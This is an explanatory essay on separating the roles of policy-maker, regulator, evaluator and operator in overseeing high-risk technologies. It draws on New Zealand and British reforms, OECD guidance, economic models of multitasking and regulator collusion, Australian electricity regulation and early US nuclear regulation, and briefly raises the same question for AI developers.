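# Separating regulator, evaluator and operator in the oversight of high-risk technologies

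## The three roles and the ways of separating them

High-risk technologies such as nuclear reactors, airliners and offshore oil wells need an operator to run them, a regulator to make and enforce safety rules, and an evaluator to find out whether they are safe. Above these three, a policy-maker, usually a ministry or legislature, decides whether a country should have the technology and how much to spend on it. A single government department has often held several of these roles at once. Many governments have since moved some of the roles into separate bodies, on the view that people whose job is to expand an activity are poor judges of its dangers, and some have later recombined them. Governments now face the same choice over companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

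A town's water supply illustrates the roles. The policy-maker decides that the town will have piped water, what it may cost and which districts to connect first. The regulator is the public body that sets binding limits on lead or bacteria, grants or refuses a permit for the treatment works, and punishes breaches. The evaluator takes samples, tests them and reports the results, and may or may not have the power to act on a bad one. The operator runs the reservoir, the treatment works and the pipes, either to earn money or to deliver a public service. In AI, the operator's role is split between a developer, which builds and trains a model, and a deployer, which puts it to use, though one company may do both.

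One body can hold several of these jobs. A town council that owns its waterworks, sets the local rules and sends its own chemist to take the samples holds all four. In an annex to its *Recommendation of the Council on Regulatory Policy and Governance* (2012), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, advises governments to clearly separate local authorities' roles as regulators and as service providers. The evaluator's place is the least settled. Samples can go to the waterworks' own laboratory, to the regulator's, or to a private laboratory that the waterworks chooses and pays.

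### Which jobs can come apart

A government can separate policy from regulation, so that ministers set goals but do not rule on individual permits. It can separate regulation from operation, so that a waterworks, for example, does not license itself. It can also separate evaluation from any of the other functions. Accident investigation can be kept separate from regulation because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator's own rule, or an inspection it skipped, helped to cause the accident.

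A country can make one of these splits and not the others. New Zealand made nearly all of them in transport. Margaret Mabbett, an official at the State Services Commission, which then oversaw the public service, describes the result in a draft paper from about 2019 (*How “independence” drives governance and form choices*). Before 1988, one large Transport Department made policy, regulated safety, investigated accidents and policed the roads. By the time she wrote, a policy ministry took transport rules through Cabinet, three regulators designed and enforced the rules for aviation, shipping and land transport, and one commission investigated serious accidents in every mode of transport without assigning fault.

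New Zealand kept nearly all of its gambling oversight in one department. Keith Manch, then head of the shipping regulator Maritime New Zealand, wrote on Regulatory Frontlines in August 2019 that the Department of Internal Affairs both advised on gambling policy and enforced gambling law. Censorship was partly split between the Ministry of Justice, which made the policy, and Internal Affairs, which enforced it.

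### Capture, self-review and the dual mandate

People who argue for separation usually point to one of three faults. Capture means that a regulator or evaluator comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. For example, a water inspector who hopes for a job at the waterworks might let a run of bad samples pass. Self-review means that a body judges its own work, as when the engineers who designed a filter also certify that it removes bacteria. A dual mandate legally requires one body both to promote an activity and to regulate its safety, as when a water board must connect every house within five years and also close unsafe wells.

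Reorganisation can remove some of these faults more easily than others. A legislature can repeal a dual mandate, and self-review ends once someone else does the checking. Capture is harder to remove this way, since a separate inspectorate still meets the same few companies every week and still recruits from them. *Roles and Responsibilities in Policy Management*, a Commonwealth guide to public-service reform, makes the similar point that freeing policy advice from one part of the public service achieves little if an outside interest group then captures it.

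### Degrees of separation

Functional separation keeps two roles in one organisation but puts them in different divisions with separate reporting lines. Structural separation puts them in different organisations, each with its own head, staff and budget. In practice there are more than two arrangements, and Mabbett, drawing on earlier research, sorts them by their legal, managerial, policy and financial independence. A body can have a high degree of one kind of independence and little of another.

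The mildest form of separation is to put operation and evaluation in different divisions of the same organization. This is cheap, and at a water utility, for example, it prevents the same engineer from both treating the water and certifying it as fit to drink. But both divisions still report to the same managers, who can move staff and money between them and settle disputes before anyone outside the organization hears of them.

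With separate reporting lines, testers do not report to the manager whose work they test, so that manager cannot suppress their results. Internal audit works this way. A statute can strengthen the separation. New Zealand law bars ministers from influencing many individual decisions that officials make inside ordinary departments, and it assigns regulatory decisions on gambling specifically to the office of Secretary of Internal Affairs. Testers with a protected reporting line can still be pressured through budgets and promotion, because their department's chief executive controls both.

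A separate agency under the same minister has its own head and staff, and often its own statute. In New Zealand, regulators are commonly Crown agents, such as Maritime New Zealand. A minister must put any formal direction to a Crown agent in writing and publish it, which makes it much harder to give a quiet order in a particular case. Ministers can still apply informal pressure, and Mabbett notes that they often do so in meetings with the chairs of boards they have appointed. If the same minister is also responsible for water supply, the minister must now deal with the conflict between supply and purity.

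Putting the regulator under a separate ministry means that one minister no longer oversees both the regulator and the operator. A health minister, for example, can then object in cabinet to what the public works minister wants, and their colleagues hear both cases. But both ministers belong to the same government, and when it wants the works to open, the health minister may lose the argument or decide not to start it. The finance ministry also still has some control over the regulator's budget.

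The strongest form is a body with its own income and heads who serve fixed terms. Ministers lose their two most direct threats if they cannot dismiss the head for an unwelcome ruling or cut the body's budget the following year. The protection is seldom complete. A head who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Ministers usually have a say in setting levies on industry, which makes that income less independent than it looks. Most New Zealand bodies with an independent mandate compete for funds in the government's budget. The Auditor-General and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about administrative decisions, are better protected because a committee of Parliament sets their funding.

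The table gives the main forms within New Zealand's executive government, as Mabbett describes them.

| Form | Who appoints the head or board | Bound by government policy? | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | State Services Commissioner | Yes | Government budget |
| Crown agent | Usually the responsible minister | Must give effect to it | Government budget, sometimes levies |
| Autonomous Crown entity | Usually the Governor-General, on ministers' advice | Ministers can direct it to "have regard to" policy | Government budget, sometimes outside income |
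| Independent Crown entity | Usually the Governor-General, on ministers' advice | No, unless its own statute provides for it | Government budget, sometimes outside income |

None of these forms of separation stops a regulator from depending on the operator's data. The people at the waterworks know which pump failed last night, but the regulator knows only if they record it and pass it on. Legal powers to demand documents and enter the site help, and so do the regulator's own instruments, but a regulator can have a fixed-term head and a secure levy and still have none of these. Staffing is a related difficulty, because most people who understand a treatment plant learned their trade in one.

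Formal rules are therefore an uncertain guide to how a regulator behaves. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) finds that undue influence can come through finance, leadership, staff behaviour and the political cycle. Mabbett reports that the political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop compared regulators' independence on paper with their independence in practice. Among factors outside the law, independence in practice was associated with an agency's age, its links to other agencies and the number of political actors whose consent a government needs before it can act. People who study public auditors worry about the same gap. The OECD's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (May 2026) makes recommendations on the independence in practice of the national bodies that audit governments.

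### The reforms in New Zealand and Britain

Individual industries had separated these roles before, but New Zealand and Britain made separation a working rule for government as a whole. Britain's programme was called Next Steps. According to the Home Civil Service's *Improving Management in Government*, a meeting with the Prime Minister on 22 October 1987 agreed that the government should commit itself to the programme. Executive agencies with more managerial freedom took over delivering services, while their parent departments kept responsibility for policy. The OECD's *Public Sector Modernisation* (2003) counted 131 such agencies created since 1988, employing more than three-quarters of the civil service.

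New Zealand went further. Graham Scott, who led its public-sector reforms as Secretary to the Treasury, writes in *Public Management in New Zealand* (2001) that one catalyst was an irrigation scheme in the Maniototo district that overran its budget by some 40 million dollars in the early 1980s. An inquiry found that several parties were involved in the scheme and that none had enough control or information to answer for it. Scott lists the separation of policy-making from operations among five principles behind the restructuring. For example, the Ministry of Justice kept policy advice, while one new department ran the courts and another ran the prisons.

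His stated reason was the quality of advice. In a passage from *Government Reform in New Zealand* (Scott 1996), quoted in Regulatory Frontlines, he accepts that the agencies administering a policy have useful knowledge, but he objects to most of the government's advice on policy and money coming from bodies with "a direct interest in the service delivery". For example, a prison service asked whether the country needs more prisons is likely to say yes. Consultants who planned the restructuring of the Ministry of Defence in 1988 similarly argued that no operating agency should have a monopoly on advice. *Roles and Responsibilities in Policy Management* adds that a body with both jobs does each of them badly, because daily pressures crowd out long-term planning and policy work draws good staff away from running the service.

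"Operations" in these debates covered everything that carries out a policy, including enforcement, so inspecting a casino counted as operations just as running a prison did. The doctrine therefore separates the policy-maker from both the regulator and the operator, but it does not by itself separate the regulator from the operator. A government could follow it fully and still have one agency that both runs the waterworks and decides whether the water meets the required standard.

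By Scott's own account, the separations worked for simple goods such as telephone and postal services, but much less well where the government kept a strong interest in owning the provider and also acted on behalf of the consumer. Health was the clearest disappointment. The reformers had made the ministry the funder, a separate authority the purchaser and the hospitals the providers. Many hospitals were local monopolies, so the purchasers had no alternative, and the government abandoned the design in 2000. Small policy ministries also struggled to gather enough skilled people. Scott replies that nobody had shown large merged departments to work better. That is fair, but the case for either side still rests more on experience than on measurement.

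Elsewhere the favourable evidence came mostly from governments assessing their own reforms. The OECD cites a British report of "revolutionary changes" in the culture and accountability of services, and a 2002 Dutch evaluation that found agencies improved efficiency. It also lists complaints from countries that had delegated a great deal, including poor coordination, duplicated work and weaker political control.

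This model is hard to apply to safety regulation. SIGMA, a joint OECD and European Union programme that advises on public administration, says in *Drafting a Concept Paper on the Organisational Structure* that an agency under a performance contract works best when its output is easy to count, such as driving licences or passports. A safety inspectorate can count its inspections but hardly the accidents it prevented. The successes with telephones and post are therefore only weak evidence for splitting up a safety regulator.

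Mabbett reports that by about 2019 New Zealand's government had recombined many formerly separate agencies, and that some at the State Services Commission were coming to see the proliferation of agencies as unwieldy. She argues that a separate organisation is only one way to secure independence. Manch had heard the same complaints about friction between policy and operational staff from integrated departments as from separated ones, and attributed the friction mainly to other causes. One, which he takes from the country's Productivity Commission, was a habit of writing rules and then leaving them alone until something went badly wrong.

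### What the OECD advises

The OECD's advice to governments is more cautious than the early New Zealand doctrine. Its 2012 Recommendation, which is not legally binding, calls for a consistent policy on regulatory agencies so that their decisions are impartial and free of conflicts of interest. It advises governments to consider making a regulator independent where public confidence depends on it, where government bodies and private firms come under the same rules, and where decisions have large economic effects on the regulated parties and the agency's impartiality needs protection. It does not recommend independence for every regulator. A town with one public waterworks and one private supplier fits the second condition, because a regulator within the town government would be judging its employer's competitor.

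The law should state an independent regulator's objectives and powers, and outsiders should evaluate its performance regularly. The OECD's later best-practice principles for regulators list clarity of role first, ahead of preventing undue influence. The OECD also cautions against creating many institutions whose powers overlap or conflict, which is close to the lesson New Zealand officials had drawn.

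The OECD's 2019 review found that governments had followed the Recommendation unevenly. The most systematic data since then come from *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire et al.), which surveyed 149 regulators in 42 countries on their independence, accountability and scope of action. The survey covers economic regulators in energy, communications, rail, air transport and water, so it is a better guide to the bodies that oversee water charges than to those that judge whether the water is safe to drink.

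## The arguments for and against one body with two jobs

A government that makes one body responsible for both promoting a technology and keeping it safe relies on the same officials to pursue both goals. Whether they do depends on how much of their work outsiders can see, what helps their careers, and who tries to influence them. In economists' models of each of these factors, splitting the jobs improves safety under some conditions and worsens it under others.

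### Effort goes to the measured job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the employer pays for results on the tasks that are easier to measure, the employee works harder at those and spends less time on the rest. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

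A homeowner can easily see whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder was careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if careful work is essential, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder does not mind financial risk. This result depends on the assumption that people willingly do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the employer asks when no bonus draws them toward one task.

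They also give a formula for the case of one measurable and one unmeasurable task. The best reward per unit of measured work is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measurable and the unmeasurable task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the employee does more of it. The employee's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of chance in the measurement. The important term is C₁₂. If work on one task makes the other harder, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward the measured task less. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer can reward the measured task more.

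In an example with invented numbers, a public agency gains 1 for each unit of promotion effort p and 0.4 for each unit of safety effort s. The gain from promotion is larger because new power stations are easier to count than prevented accidents. Effort reduces the agency's total gain by ½p² + ½s² + g·p·s, where g corresponds to C₁₂.

Suppose first that g = 0.5, so the jobs compete. If the agency does no safety work, it raises promotion until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at p = 1. A first small amount of safety work would then bring in 0.4 per unit but cost 0.5 per unit, because it makes the promotion work harder, so the agency does none. A separate safety body has no promotion work to disrupt, so it raises its effort to s = 0.4.

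Now suppose g = −0.5, so the jobs help each other. The joint agency's best choices satisfy p = 1 + 0.5s and s = 0.4 + 0.5p, which gives p = 1.6 and s = 1.2. Two separate bodies would choose p = 1 and s = 0.4, so splitting the agency cuts safety effort by two-thirds.

| g | Joint agency: promotion | Joint agency: safety | Separate bodies: promotion | Separate bodies: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
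| 0.5 (jobs compete) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 (no effect on each other) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 (jobs help each other) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.4 |

With these rewards, whether a split raises or lowers safety effort depends on the sign of g. A smaller positive g gives a milder version of the first case. At g = 0.2, the joint agency makes some safety effort, but only about 0.21.

In a real agency, g is likely to be positive if both jobs draw on the same staff hours, or if a bad inspection report delays a project that the agency head's reputation depends on. It is likely to be negative if people learn how a plant fails by helping to run it. These conditions can exist in the same agency. No agency's accounts record g, so arguments about it have to rely on indirect evidence, such as case histories or Christopher Carrigan's statistical comparison of agencies.

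The example also holds the rewards fixed, but a government might change them instead of splitting the agency. With g = 0.5, doubling the return on safety from 0.4 to 0.8 leads the joint agency to choose s = 0.4 and p = 0.8. This requires a usable measure of safety work. Without one, the government can halve the return on promotion to 0.5, which gives s = 0.2 and p = 0.4. That increases safety work somewhat but greatly reduces promotion.

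Another assumption is that the two jobs stop affecting each other once separate bodies do them. That is reasonable if the jobs conflicted because they competed for one manager's attention. It is wrong if promotion itself makes safety work harder, for example because a building boom leaves inspectors with more sites than they can visit. If each body's work still affected the other's as much as before, and each took that fully into account, they would put exactly the same effort into each job as the joint agency did, so the split would change nothing. Similarly, when the jobs help each other, separate bodies lose little if they share everything they learn.

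Holmstrom and Milgrom come closest to a direct argument for separate bodies when they ask how to divide many tasks between two identical employees. They conclude that one employee should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, with no task shared. The employer can then strongly reward performance on the easily measured tasks without drawing effort away from the rest. For a government, this would mean a body that promotes the technology and has demanding targets, and a separate safety body with few or none.

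They call this part of the work a first pass and list what it leaves out. They assume that all tasks compete equally for attention, which rules out a negative g. They also assume that the employer can regroup tasks freely, although speed and quality on a production line often depend on the same movements. A reactor's cost and safety are similarly hard to separate, because the same design decisions determine much of both. The evidence they cite is from American studies of electronics firms in the 1980s, which found that companies tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, but a safety inspectorate is very different from a sales force.

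### Careers and clear missions

Few officials earn bonuses, so a theory about bonuses explains only part of their motivation. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) argues that civil servants and politicians are motivated mainly by their future careers. He builds on an earlier model by Holmstrom and on joint research with Mathias Dewatripont.

An official wants future employers to think she is able, and they judge her by her results. But her results on a task are evidence of ability only if she tried. Tirole's example is a lawyer at the US Department of Justice. If law firms judge her by the number of cases she wins, she will concentrate on winning and neglect whether the cases make economic sense. The firms know this, so they are right to ignore the economics of her cases, which leaves her with no career incentive to attend to it.

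In outline, the argument for a single task runs as follows.

1. The official has an ability θ that nobody knows, including her, and earns a fixed salary today.
2. Her result is x = θ·e, where e is effort that outsiders cannot see.
3. Tomorrow's salary equals the ability that employers infer from x, given the effort they believe she made.
4. If they expect no effort, they learn nothing from the result. Effort then earns her nothing, so she makes none.
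5. If they expect her to try, extra effort makes her look more able. She works up to the point where e·c′(e) = δ·θ̄. Here c′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, θ̄ is average ability, and δ is the weight she gives to the future.

If her disutility from effort e is ½e², average ability is 1 and δ is 0.81, she chooses an effort of 0.9. Zero effort is equally stable with the same numbers. On a fixed salary she would prefer zero effort, because working hard does not ultimately mislead anyone about her ability.

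When an official has two tasks, outsiders may watch the first, in which case she drops the second, or the reverse. They may also be unsure which task she is pursuing, which Tirole calls a fuzzy mission. They then give her less than full credit for success and less than full blame for failure, and in the cases Tirole and Dewatripont worked out, she works less hard than she would with a known mission. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole develop this into a theory of government agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1998), a working paper published in final form the next year. They find that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, fuzzy missions weaken them further, and specialisation strengthens them. Agencies with several missions also receive less autonomy.

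The case for splitting an agency is that when a body has one job that outsiders recognise, its staff can build a reputation by doing that job well. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson on agencies that give only perfunctory attention to tasks outside their central mission. American diplomats take little interest in embassy security, and power engineers at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, think harder about efficient generators than about the environment.

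The theory depends on several conditions, and safety regulation meets some of them poorly. People who can promote or hire an official must be able to see her results. A safety body's successes are hard to see, so even a separate one with a clear mission may give its staff little chance to prove themselves. The official must also care about her future career, which a head close to retirement may not. Finally, the argument for a single mission depends on how officials prove their ability. If one success is enough, an official with two tasks will put all her effort into one. But if she must succeed at both, she has a reason to work on both, and a joint agency can do well.

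A clear mission can also be the wrong one. Tirole stresses that society may not want the mission officials choose or the amount of energy they put into it. An agency can also develop a mission without separation. Gifford Pinchot used staff training and tight management to give the US Forest Service the job of managing forests, rather than only studying them. Professional standards can have a similar effect. At the Federal Trade Commission, lawyers stress the legal side of a case and economists stress the economic side.

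### Why two regulators are harder to bribe

The models so far assume that nobody is trying to corrupt the officials. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, drop that assumption and ask how a government should arrange its regulators if a company can buy their silence. The bribe can be cash, a promised job or simply an easy working relationship. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, a preliminary draft, explains the mechanism and sets out a related model.

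1. A company supplies a public service at a unit cost that is either low or high, and only the company knows which.
2. The government must pay enough to keep a high-cost company in business, so a low-cost company makes an extra profit.
3. A regulator sometimes finds proof that the cost is low. If the regulator reports it, the government pays less and the extra profit disappears.
4. The company can therefore offer the regulator a share of that profit for hiding the proof. To prevent the deal, the government has to make reporting worth at least as much.
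5. Now give two regulators different means of inspection, so that each sometimes finds proof. When one of them reports, there is no extra profit left with which to bribe the other. Deals become harder to arrange and the government can prevent them more cheaply.

Suppose silence is worth 10 to the company and the government pays 6 to any regulator who reports. A single regulator with all the proof will accept 7 to say nothing, and the company keeps 3. If two regulators each hold proof, the company must pay each of them more than 6, for a total of more than 12, which exceeds the 10 that silence is worth. If only one has found anything, a bribe of 7 is still enough to silence that regulator, but the company may not know whether the other will report later.

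This depends on each regulator's proof being enough by itself. If one inspector has the maintenance records, another has the test results, and only the two together reveal a fault, the company needs to silence just one inspector and can choose whichever costs less.

For Laffont, the most serious weakness is instead that the models assume the regulators do not collude with each other. If they can make any deal they like, they are in effect one regulator. The government can make collusion harder by preventing each regulator from learning what the other knows, but Laffont accepts that having to do this makes separation less valuable. He also warns against having two bodies supervise each other, since each can then agree to keep quiet about the other in return for the same treatment.

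The government also has to change the regulators' rewards once there are two of them, because the benefit comes from exploiting their lack of coordination. If it doesn't, Laffont notes, several independent officials may each demand a bribe and corruption may get worse. The 1999 result also holds only for what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which are deals the company would accept whatever its true costs.

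The model divides one supervising job between two supervisors, so it gives no direct reason to stop a safety regulator from also promoting the industry, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It is more useful for deciding where to place the evaluator, because it supports having a second inspector who uses separate instruments and reports separately to the government. Governments can also change who pays the evaluator, as an experiment with auditors in Gujarat, India, did.

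Laffont describes another model, by Dewatripont and Tirole, that bears more directly on a dual mandate. In it, an official must investigate whether to enlarge an airport or close one of its runways. Strong evidence for only one option leads to that change, while evidence for both or neither leaves the airport as it is. Nobody can see how hard she looked, so the government can reward her only when a change follows. Once she has found good reasons to enlarge the airport, she has no motive to look for reasons to close the runway, because finding them would cancel the decision and her reward. If each option has its own investigator, both investigators keep looking for evidence.

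Tirole uses the same reasoning to explain why governments have ministries that disagree, such as a transport ministry that wants to spend and a finance ministry that looks for reasons not to. Someone above both ministries must be able to weigh the arguments they present. The ministries also lose some coordination, and Laffont thinks the size of that loss should be settled by evidence rather than theory.

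### What a split costs

The most visible drawback of a second body is that good projects need two approvals. Laffont calculates the effect with a method from the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. If each body alone would approve 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, requiring both to agree lets through 64% of the good projects and 4% of the bad. If either can approve, 96% of the good and 36% of the bad get through.

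Requiring both to agree therefore blocks 16 more of every hundred good projects and 16 more of every hundred bad ones. With equal error rates like these, the requirement is worthwhile when the total harm expected from bad projects exceeds the total benefit expected from good ones. Laffont concludes that the stricter rule is better suited to questions that can threaten a whole society, such as public health or security. That supports a safety veto over a nuclear plant more than a veto over the plant's appearance.

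The percentages assume that the two bodies make their mistakes independently. Two regulators who read the same figures from the same operator are likely to miss the same faults. If they do, the second approval adds time but catches few of the bad projects that the first one missed.

Scarce expertise is another argument for a single body. Laffont advises poor countries to start with fairly centralised regulation of technical services such as electricity and telecommunications, perhaps even sharing one regulator among several countries, and to divide the work later as more people learn it. He finds that these countries would in theory gain most from separate regulators, because collusion and hidden information are bigger problems there, but are also least able to staff them and keep them separate. The same difficulty could arise in a rich country with a new technology that only a few hundred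 people understand.

When a joint agency is split, the separate bodies have to rebuild the informal contacts its staff had with each other. The OECD's *Independent Sector Regulators* (2019), a background note on regulators and competition authorities, says that independence can make direct cooperation harder. It lists remedies including written agreements between agencies, staff exchanges and joint reports. These help, but they take staff time that could be spent on inspections.

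A regulator with only one purpose may also ignore the harm its decisions do to others. Suppose a water regulator refuses to license a treatment works because the lead level is slightly over the limit, and a district goes on drinking from polluted wells. Nobody counts the resulting illnesses against the regulator. A legislature can tell the regulator to consider the wider effects of its decisions. Tirole notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and that what is reasonable depends on the available technology, unemployment and even the weather. No one could write all that into a formal target. Telling a safety body to weigh such things also gives it back part of the second job that separation was meant to remove.

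Whether or not the two jobs are split, someone has to decide how much electricity or clean water to give up for more safety. In a joint agency, officials who know the technical details make that decision, often out of public view. After a split, disagreements between the agencies go to a minister, a cabinet or a court. More people can then see the dispute, but those who settle it usually know less about the plant.

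In *Regulatory agencies under challenge*, a 2016 collection by Eyre, Heims and colleagues, Frank Vibert doubts that policy and administration stay separate for long. An air safety regulator that lets an airport use its runways more intensively, for example, has also made a decision about the surrounding roads and railways. Independent agencies have their own expert authority and sometimes lead on policy, while politicians keep finding reasons to intervene. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the two a formal place to meet, a council of financial regulators under the Secretary of the Treasury that watches for risks to the whole financial system.

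Vibert also lists avoiding blame among the reasons people give for the spread of independent agencies. A minister can point to the regulator when a decision is unpopular, and the regulator can point to the law it has to apply. The public may find it harder to hold anyone responsible than when one department did everything.

### Splitting rule-making from enforcement in Australian electricity

Australia provides an unusual test of several of these objections, although it concerns the prices of electricity networks rather than their safety. In 2005 it split the regulation of companies that own power lines in its National Electricity Market between two bodies. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes the rules, and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) applies them, including by setting how much revenue each company may collect. Before then, the national competition authority regulated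 transmission and state commissions regulated local distribution, each doing both jobs.

The main criticism comes from the Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *Bifurcation in the economic regulation of network service providers* (2015), a paper that advisers wrote for a consumer advocacy group. The advisers knew of no other country with the same arrangement. They quote the official reason from Paul Smith, then chief executive of the AEMC, who told a Senate inquiry that making rules and applying them require different analysis, knowledge and skill. They reply that this explains why the jobs might need different people, but not why they need different institutions, since many organisations employ both lawyers and engineers.

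The advisers found no public document explaining why governments chose the split, so they pieced together an explanation. State governments owned many of the local networks. According to people involved in the negotiations, the states feared that the competition authority would favour consumers over investors, and would hand over their powers only if a rule-maker answerable to them controlled the design of regulation. The advisers admit that this is hearsay, but cite as support that the word "investment" appears 23 times in the ministers' report of December 2003. An Australian government solicitor, Peter Nicholas, had offered a more principled reason in 2008, which was that the separation stops an enforcement agency from gradually extending its own powers.

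The paper's main criticism is ossification, meaning that the rules became very slow to change. Its evidence is a comparison of how Britain and Australia revised the allowance network companies receive for the cost of their debt.

In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem could both design the change and apply it. It proposed the change in June 2010 and confirmed it that October. In Australia, a group of large energy users proposed a similar change in August 2011. The AEMC reviewed it alongside other proposals until November 2012, holding two public forums and several workshops and receiving about 200 submissions. It then changed the rules to let the AER choose a method. The AER ran its own consultation, which drew about 80 more submissions, and produced a guideline that did not bind the companies. Distributors in New South Wales rejected the guideline and proposed an alternative, which the AER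 had to consider before turning it down. The way the AER finally applied its own method added 1.7 billion Australian dollars to the revenue of the state's distributors, about 550 dollars per customer connection. Full implementation would take until at least 2025.

The comparison makes Britain look somewhat better than it should, because Ofgem's wider review had started in early 2009 and Ofgem had discussed the issue privately with consumer groups and others before publishing anything. The comparison also covers only one contested rule. Still, there was clear duplication in Australia, where two bodies consulted in turn on much the same question and the companies could then reopen it.

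The paper also criticises state energy ministers for often blaming the AER for higher prices while saying little about the profits their own networks made from those prices. Asset values per connection rose rapidly from 2005 at the state-owned distributors, and the advisers' statistical analysis linked state ownership to higher asset values, revenues and operating costs.

That finding weakens the case against splitting the work between the AEMC and the AER. Privately owned distributors came under the same two bodies, yet their prices and efficiency compared well with those of the state-owned companies, so the split alone cannot explain the gap. Australia had separated rule-making from enforcement, but the states owned networks and also largely chose the people who wrote the networks' rules.

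Slow rules also have defenders. The economist Dieter Helm, whom the paper cites for the opposing view, argues that British regulators spoiled a simple system of price caps under political pressure to intervene. Investors in a power line need decades to recover their money and have reason to fear a regulator who can change the terms once the line is built. Estache and Martimort's *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions* treats a government's limited ability to commit itself as one of the basic constraints on institutions. Laffont describes models in which two regulators who do not cooperate leave a company more of its future profits than one would, which makes it less afraid to reveal its true costs now. Under those models, the slowness that consumers complained of in Australia could have been part of what reassured investors. The models apply only if the regulators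 do not collude, and they assume that protecting the company's profits serves the public, an assumption the advisers disputed where the largest investors were the state governments themselves.

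## Nuclear power: splitting the promoter from the regulator

The United States gave one agency the jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power in 1954, divided them within that agency in 1961 and assigned them to two agencies in 1975, so it is possible to see what changed at each step. Japan kept its safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. In 2025, France merged its regulator with its main evaluator, and the US government began to loosen the separation it had made in 1975.

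### One commission with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the government's monopoly on atomic energy, which was then devoted mainly to weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how the Act required the AEC to continue the weapons programme, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. The push to build nuclear plants came more from fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would build them first than from any shortage of electricity.

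From January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for utilities in its own laboratories and to waive the normal charge for their use of nuclear fuel for seven years. Its regulatory staff had to write safety rules for the same utilities when nobody knew how well steel would last inside a power reactor. That year Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, called it the great hazard that "unnecessary regulation" would end the technology before it got started. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, also pressed it to promote nuclear power. In 1956 two committee members introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, which narrowly failed.

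A dispute over a reactor near Detroit made the conflict public. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Breeders are designed to make more fuel than they use, and engineers had much less experience with them than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. In June, while the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony in August.

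The AEC's regulatory staff was more optimistic than the outside experts, and in August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

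Walker writes that the commissioners, whom he does not consider careless, found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors. The multitask model predicts something close to this for an agency with one visible job and one nearly invisible one.

The Joint Committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether to split the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that enough qualified people would join a purely regulatory body. Congress's first remedy, in 1957, therefore left promotion and regulation together in the AEC, but made the safeguards committee permanent by statute, ordered the publication of its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing for every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted,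 which gave reactor owners 500 million dollars of government accident insurance.

### Dividing the AEC from within

Three years later, in *Regulation and Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a letter of 13 December to the AEC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1960) asked for a separation "at the highest level practicable" between promotion and safety. It accepted that this could mean two agencies, but for the time being it preferred to keep promotion and safety inside the AEC, provided that one commissioner specialised in safety and that the staff who reviewed, licensed and inspected reactors had an entirely separate line of management. It also wanted those staff to have direct access to the AEC's safety research and some influence over it.

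The AEC was already working on its own plan, which Mazuzan and Walker (1984) describe in *Controlling the Atom*. At the time, the regulatory staff reported to a general manager who also supervised the promotional work and had thirteen officers under him. Commissioner Loren Olson proposed a director of regulation who would answer directly to the five commissioners. The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, objected that this would burden the commissioners with coordination and duplicate support services. The commissioners approved it anyway, partly because they thought that if they did nothing, the Joint Committee might impose something they liked less, perhaps two agencies. The change took effect in March 1961.

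In the same month two former AEC lawyers, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, published a year-long study which concluded that only a complete separation of regulation from development would be enough. When asked about the study at a press conference, President Kennedy said that there was already a "fair balance" between the two. The Joint Committee's staff thought the idea too extreme for such a young technology, and when the committee asked industry and legal scholars for their views, few of the thirty-three who replied supported a separate agency. In 1963 the AEC increased the separation within its own organization by moving its regulatory staff to different premises.

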